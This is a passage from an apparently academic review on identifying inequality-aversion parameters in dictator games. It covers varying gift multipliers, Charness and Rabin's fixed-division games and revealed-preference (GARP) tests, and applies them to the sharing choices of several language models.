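Ordinary dictator offers determine only two rates, so many combinations of guilt, envy and noise fit them equally well. Researchers can separate the three by changing what a gift is worth to the recipient and by adding choices in which the dictator has less than the recipient.

### The price at which giving starts

Suppose a dictator has 100 tokens, worth a dollar each if kept, and the recipient gets m dollars for each token given, so the price of giving is 1/m. A dictator with Fehr-Schmidt preferences gives only if β is greater than 1/(1 + m), and stops when the payoffs are equal. The same holds for the multipliers in Dodivers and Rafai's experiment. With m = 3, four rules that are hard to tell apart in the ordinary game lead to four different gifts.

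| Rule | Tokens given | Dictator gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | $100 | $0 |
| Inequality-averse, β above 1/4 | 25 | $75 | $75 |
| Always answer one half | 50 | $50 | $150 |
| Maximize the total | 100 | $0 | $300 |

When m is 1, every division has the same total, so a dictator who maximizes the total is indifferent among all gifts and may well choose an even split. A selfish model may well do the same if it misreads the game and gives the obvious answer.

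A single multiplier shows only whether β is above or below one threshold. Several multipliers put it between two.

| Multiplier (m) | Price of giving | Lowest β at which giving pays | Gift that equalizes payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.33 | 1/4 | 25 tokens |
| 1 | $1 | 1/2 | 50 tokens |
| 1/3 | $3 | 3/4 | 75 tokens |

A dictator who gives 25, 50 and 0 tokens in these three games has a β between 1/2 and 3/4. Someone with the average human value of 0.331 would give only in the game with m = 3, because they would start giving at a multiplier of about 2. Adding more multipliers narrows the range for β, much as the list of choices in Blanco and colleagues' experiment does. Even a very small multiplier cannot show that β is above 1, however. Testing that requires letting the dictator destroy money without giving the recipient anything.

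The estimate depends on choices near the threshold, where the dictator is almost indifferent and language models may be least reliable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested choices between investments and found that models ranked them consistently and avoided clearly worse ones. But moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model preferred it, as could adding a third option that was worse than one of the others in every respect. These shifts mattered mainly when the model was nearly indifferent, because they could then reverse its choice. Although the paper tested investments rather than gifts, a researcher estimating the price of giving at which a model switches should still vary the order of the options.

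### Separating guilt from noise

Varying the multiplier also solves the identification problem when choices are noisy. Below the equal-payoff gift, the rate at which offers become more likely as they rise is

((1 + m) × β − 1) / λ

This is (2β − 1)/λ when m is 1 and (4β − 1)/λ when m is 3. Subtracting twice the first value from the second cancels β and leaves 1/λ. Once λ is known, either rate gives β.

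Above the equal-payoff gift, the probability falls at the rate ((1 + m) × α + 1)/λ. Twice the rate at m = 1 minus the rate at m = 3 also equals 1/λ. This gives the researcher a second estimate of λ from a different part of the data, and so a check that ordinary dictator offers don't provide. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, the formula with a constant λ is wrong.

Phi 4 shows how much this could matter. Its published parameters are β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31, but β = 0.71, α = 0 and λ = 0.068 fit its ordinary offers just as well. The table gives the average share of the tokens that Phi 4 would give under each set of parameters, assuming that λ stays the same at every multiplier.

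| Multiplier | Published parameters | Alternative parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 57% | 34% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 22% | 29% |

With a multiplier of 1/3, the alternative version most often gives nothing, because its β is below 3/4. The published version most often gives 70 percent of the tokens, the closest it can get to equal payoffs in steps of a tenth. A few dozen responses would be enough to distinguish the two versions.

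### Choices made from behind

Changing the multiplier reveals α only when noise leads the chooser to give past equality. A more direct method is to fix the chooser's own payoff and vary the other player's. If the chooser gets $4 either way and the other player can get $4 or $8, the chooser's utilities are 4 and 4 − 4α. A chooser with a positive α picks $4 for the other player, and one with a negative α picks $8. This choice reveals the sign of α but not its size. To measure the size, the researcher has to make the chooser give up money to reduce the other player's lead.

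In one session of a larger experiment, Andreoni and Miller (2002, *Giving According to GARP*) fixed how many points each player had and let the chooser decide how much every point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If the chooser has 10 points and the other player has 130, each extra cent per point gives the chooser 10 cents but puts them another 120 cents behind. A chooser with Fehr-Schmidt preferences therefore sets the value to zero if α is greater than 10/120 and to 10 cents if it is smaller.

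| Chooser's points | Other player's points | The chooser makes points worthless if |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | α > 0.08 |
| 20 | 110 | α > 0.22 |
| 50 | 50 | never |
| 110 | 20 | β > 1.22 |
| 130 | 10 | β > 1.08 |

Unlike the multipliers, the last two rows offer a chance to destroy money. Phi 4's published parameters predict that it would make the points worthless in all four unequal cases, while the alternative parameters predict it would never do so. Among people, Andreoni and Miller found that 23 percent were willing to give up some of their own money to reduce the other player's payoff.

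### Charness and Rabin's games

A choice between two fixed divisions can test the same thresholds without asking the dictator to state a number. Charness and Rabin (2002) designed several such games to see whether people care more about equality or about the total payoff. In four of them, a Fehr-Schmidt dictator's choice depends on a single parameter.

| Option X: dictator, other | Option Y: dictator, other | Takes Y if | People who took Y |
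|---|---|---|---|
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | β > 0.2 | 73% |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | β > 0.5 | 22% |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | α > 0.33 | 0% |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | α < −0.07 | 48% |

The top two rows roughly match Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, in which 70 percent of people have a β of at least 0.25 and 40 percent have a β of 0.6. The bottom two rows contradict it. Since 70 percent of people in the distribution have an α of at least 0.5, 70 percent should have chosen to leave both players with nothing rather than take 200 while the other player got 800, but nobody did. Almost half also gave up 25 to turn an even split into one that left them far behind, which no one with a positive α would do.

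A responder offered a fifth of the pot in the ultimatum game faces the same payoffs as in the third row, and many responders refuse. In the ultimatum game, however, another player chose to offer them so little. An α calculated from refusals may therefore include a wish to punish the proposer, and it may not predict what someone would choose when nobody has treated them badly.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave six of these games to Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, all available by the end of 2024. Each model played each game 100 times at a temperature of 1. When the prompt gave them no particular motive, Llama tended to choose selfishly and the other three tended to maximize the total payoff. Each model was fairly consistent. None chose much like the human subjects, even though the original paper was almost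 certainly in their training data.

An even split may not show a preference for equality if the agent tends to maximize the total payoff. In the last row of the table, a total-maximizer turns down an even split that would also have paid it more. In an ordinary dictator game, every division has the same total, so this agent has no reason to prefer one over another. If GPT-4o splits $100 evenly, it may be choosing the most obvious of several options it values equally. This agrees with Dodivers and Rafai's finding that altruism explained GPT-4o's gifts better than inequality aversion did.

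Einwiller and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B usually split the pot evenly and often gave most of it away, yet looked selfish when it chose between fixed divisions. The prompts differed in many ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered, but a guilt parameter estimated from one task would not have predicted the model's choices in the other.

Horton and colleagues also told the models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff, and the models mostly complied. The main exception was a game in which the dictator could either take 200 and give the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. Llama and DeepSeek did not choose the equal option in this game, even when told to care only about fairness. A model can therefore make the choices that each motive implies, and its choices without instructions show which motive it follows by default.

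### Predicting other games

Fehr and Schmidt kept their parameters fixed and tested them on other games. Horton and colleagues ran a similar test with language models, though they wanted to simulate people, not measure what language models prefer. They looked for the mixture of fair, total-maximizing and selfish agents that best reproduced the human choices in the six dictator games. For three of the four language models, the best mixture contained no agents instructed to be fair, and for GPT-4o it contained 10 percent.

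They then applied these mixtures to two-stage games, in which one player can accept a given division or let the other player choose between two others. The mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094 in predicting how often people chose each option, compared with 0.182 for the same language models without instructions. Weights fitted to simple divisions of money carried over to games with a different structure.

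In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) investigated when this works. They point out that a prompt telling GPT-4o to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 could perfectly reproduce people's offers in a $20 dictator game, but would make no sense with only $5 to divide. Testing the prompt with a different amount to divide would expose this problem, but testing it on $20 offers that had been set aside would not, because those offers come from the same game.

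Manning and Horton's main experiments used a game in which two players each request between $11 and $20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets a bonus. They gave GPT-4o prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture of prompts that best matched published data on people's choices. For comparison, they tried prompts based on historical figures, personality types or instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but not in others.

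The strategic prompts did better on new games. In four games that Manning and Horton designed afterward, the prompts reduced the prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with GPT-4o without extra instructions. Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, their agents assigned about 1.5 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o to the actions people took.

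These games involve anticipating another player rather than sharing, so they don't measure guilt or envy. But the method applies directly to the Fehr-Schmidt parameters. A researcher could fit β, α and λ to gifts at multipliers of 1 and 3, then predict the gifts at 1/3 and the choices in Charness and Rabin's games. An estimate that only describes the answers to one prompt would probably fail to predict them.

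### Testing choices without a formula

All of these tests assume the Fehr-Schmidt formula. A revealed-preference test instead checks whether any reasonable utility function could account for the choices. Andreoni and Miller ran one in which 176 people each played eight or eleven dictator games, dividing 40 to 100 tokens in each game. A token was worth one to four points to the dictator if kept and one to four points to the recipient if passed, so the price of giving ranged from 0.25 to 4.

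If someone chooses division A when B was also within their budget, they reveal that they like A at least as much as B. If they also choose B over C, the chain of choices reveals that they like A at least as much as C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that someone who has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, never chooses B when A would have left them with tokens to spare. By Afriat's theorem (1967), choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function could have produced them.

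Two of Andreoni and Miller's budgets, each with 40 tokens, illustrate a violation. In the first, a token is worth 3 points if kept and 1 if passed. In the second, it is worth 1 if kept and 3 if passed. A dictator would commit a violation by passing 35 tokens in the first game and 5 in the second.

| Value if kept, passed | Tokens passed | Dictator's points | Recipient's points |
|---|---|---|---|
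| 3, 1 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

In each game, the dictator could have produced the division chosen in the other game with about 27 tokens and used the remaining 13 to make both players better off. No increasing utility function over the two payoffs can explain both choices.

The size of a violation also matters, because a small slip is different from a random choice. The critical cost efficiency index measures size by shrinking the budgets used in the comparisons until no violation remains. Here the budgets must shrink to 27/40 of their size, so the index is 0.67. Choices without violations have an index of 1, and researchers often treat 0.95 as the lowest acceptable value.

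Of the 176 people, 18 violated at least one version of the axiom, but only three had an index below 0.95. To check whether the test was easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller also simulated people who chose at random. Of these simulated people, 78 percent violated the axiom with eight budgets and 95 percent with eleven.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which adapts such tests to language models, warns that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if one of the chosen divisions lies exactly on another budget's limit. This happened to most of the 18 people in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, so a researcher should report the number of violations as well as the index. The paper also suggests keeping the model's role or persona the same within each batch of choices. Otherwise, the test may count differences between roles or personas as inconsistency.

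### GPT-3.5's prices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. For social preferences, the model divided 100 points between itself and another person in 25 games with randomly chosen prices, and the researchers repeated the set 100 times. The model committed no violations in 81 of the 100 sets. Its average index was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people who completed the same task. The test was demanding, since almost all simulated random choosers failed it.

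The result depended on how the prompt expressed the prices. When Chen and colleagues replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves the options unchanged, the average index fell to 0.698. Giving the model a list of 11 divisions to choose from lowered it less, to 0.871. Similar changes also made people less consistent, but to a smaller degree. The same model could therefore look more consistent than people or far less consistent, depending on prompt details unrelated to the payoffs.

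Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 chose the midpoint in the reworded version because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things. This can explain only part of its behavior, because a model that always gave half its points would satisfy GARP perfectly. The low index means that GPT-3.5 departed from the midpoint in ways that no stable rule about payoffs would produce.

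For the original wording, they fitted a more flexible utility function, in which one number sets the weight on each person's payoff and another sets how readily the player trades one payoff for the other. The table applies their estimates to the 100-token games. The last column shows a dictator with a β of 0.9.

| Multiplier | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People | Inequality-averse dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
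| 1/3 | 22 tokens | 11 tokens | 75 tokens |
| 1 | 48 tokens | 18 tokens | 50 tokens |
| 3 | 75 tokens | 27 tokens | 25 tokens |

In the ordinary game, GPT-3.5 behaves almost exactly like the inequality-averse dictator. At the other two prices, it does nearly the opposite, giving more when its gifts benefit the recipient more. A guilt parameter fitted to its offers in the ordinary game would have been above or close to 1/2 and predicted the wrong response to every change in price.

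Dodivers and Rafai, by contrast, concluded that GPT-3.5 gave half as a focal answer regardless of the multiplier. The two studies used different prompts, and Chen and colleagues' results show how much GPT-3.5's choices depended on the way prices were presented. Neither pattern supports inequality aversion.

### Consistency without the Fehr-Schmidt form

All four rules in the first table of this section satisfy GARP: keeping everything, equalizing payoffs, always giving half the tokens, and maximizing the total payoff. Satisfying GARP therefore does not single out the Fehr-Schmidt model, and it cannot distinguish fairness from a focal answer that never changes.

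Fehr-Schmidt dictators also always pass, although their utility function doesn't have the shape that Afriat's theorem describes. With a positive α, they dislike it when a player who is already ahead of them gets more, so their utility does not always increase with the other player's payoff. They still pass because, in ordinary budgets, they never give past the point of equality and so choose as if α were zero. These budgets therefore reveal no more about their envy than a standard dictator game does, which is why Andreoni and Miller needed the extra choices about the value of a point.

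To test the Fehr-Schmidt form itself, a researcher has to look at the pattern of gifts. Without noise, the formula implies that a dictator either gives nothing or equalizes payoffs, unless exactly indifferent. It also implies a single cutoff price. A dictator with β = 0.6 equalizes payoffs whenever the price of giving is below $1.50 and gives nothing when it is higher.

Many of Andreoni and Miller's subjects did not behave this way. About 23 percent were perfectly selfish and 14 percent always equalized payoffs, and the formula can explain both. Another 6 percent gave everything when their tokens were worth more to the recipient, which the formula can't explain without a negative α. Most of the others fell in between. The table compares the average share of tokens that subjects passed with the share implied by Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of β.

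| Price of giving | People | Fehr and Schmidt's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.33 | 32% | 10 to 18% |
| 0.5 | 30 to 32% | 13% |
| 1 | 17 to 24% | 20% |
| 2 | 21% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 9% | 0% |

The distribution predicts average giving well at a price of 1, the only price in an ordinary dictator game, but underestimates it at every other price. Data from ordinary games alone would not have revealed this error.

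### Newer models

No one appears to have published a GARP test of how a language model released in 2026 divides money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one difficulty in applying the theory behind GARP to language models is that it assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. Dictator games with prices state the budget, but the test would have to show whether 25 separate conversations come from a single agent in the relevant sense.

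Abels and colleagues provide the closest recent evidence, from tests of Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Their choice tasks included dictator budgets with different prices of giving and pairs of fixed divisions, some with the model ahead of the other player and some with it behind.

Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's, and almost no weight to the gap between the two payoffs. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, β was about 0.5 and α about −0.5. An agent with these values maximizes the total payoff. It would give everything away at a multiplier of 3 and nothing at 1/3, and in an ordinary dictator game it would be indifferent among all possible gifts. If one of these models split a pot evenly, its β would appear to be at least 1/2, although its other choices give almost no weight to equality.

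In the games with a scripted partner, the fitted weights on the partner's payoff and on inequality were instead close to zero, so both β and α would be about zero. To check whether poor planning could explain the difference, Abels and colleagues looked only at the final round, when the model has no later moves to consider. The models still earned more for themselves than the weights from the simpler tasks predicted. Each game had only one description, so the wording may explain some of the difference.
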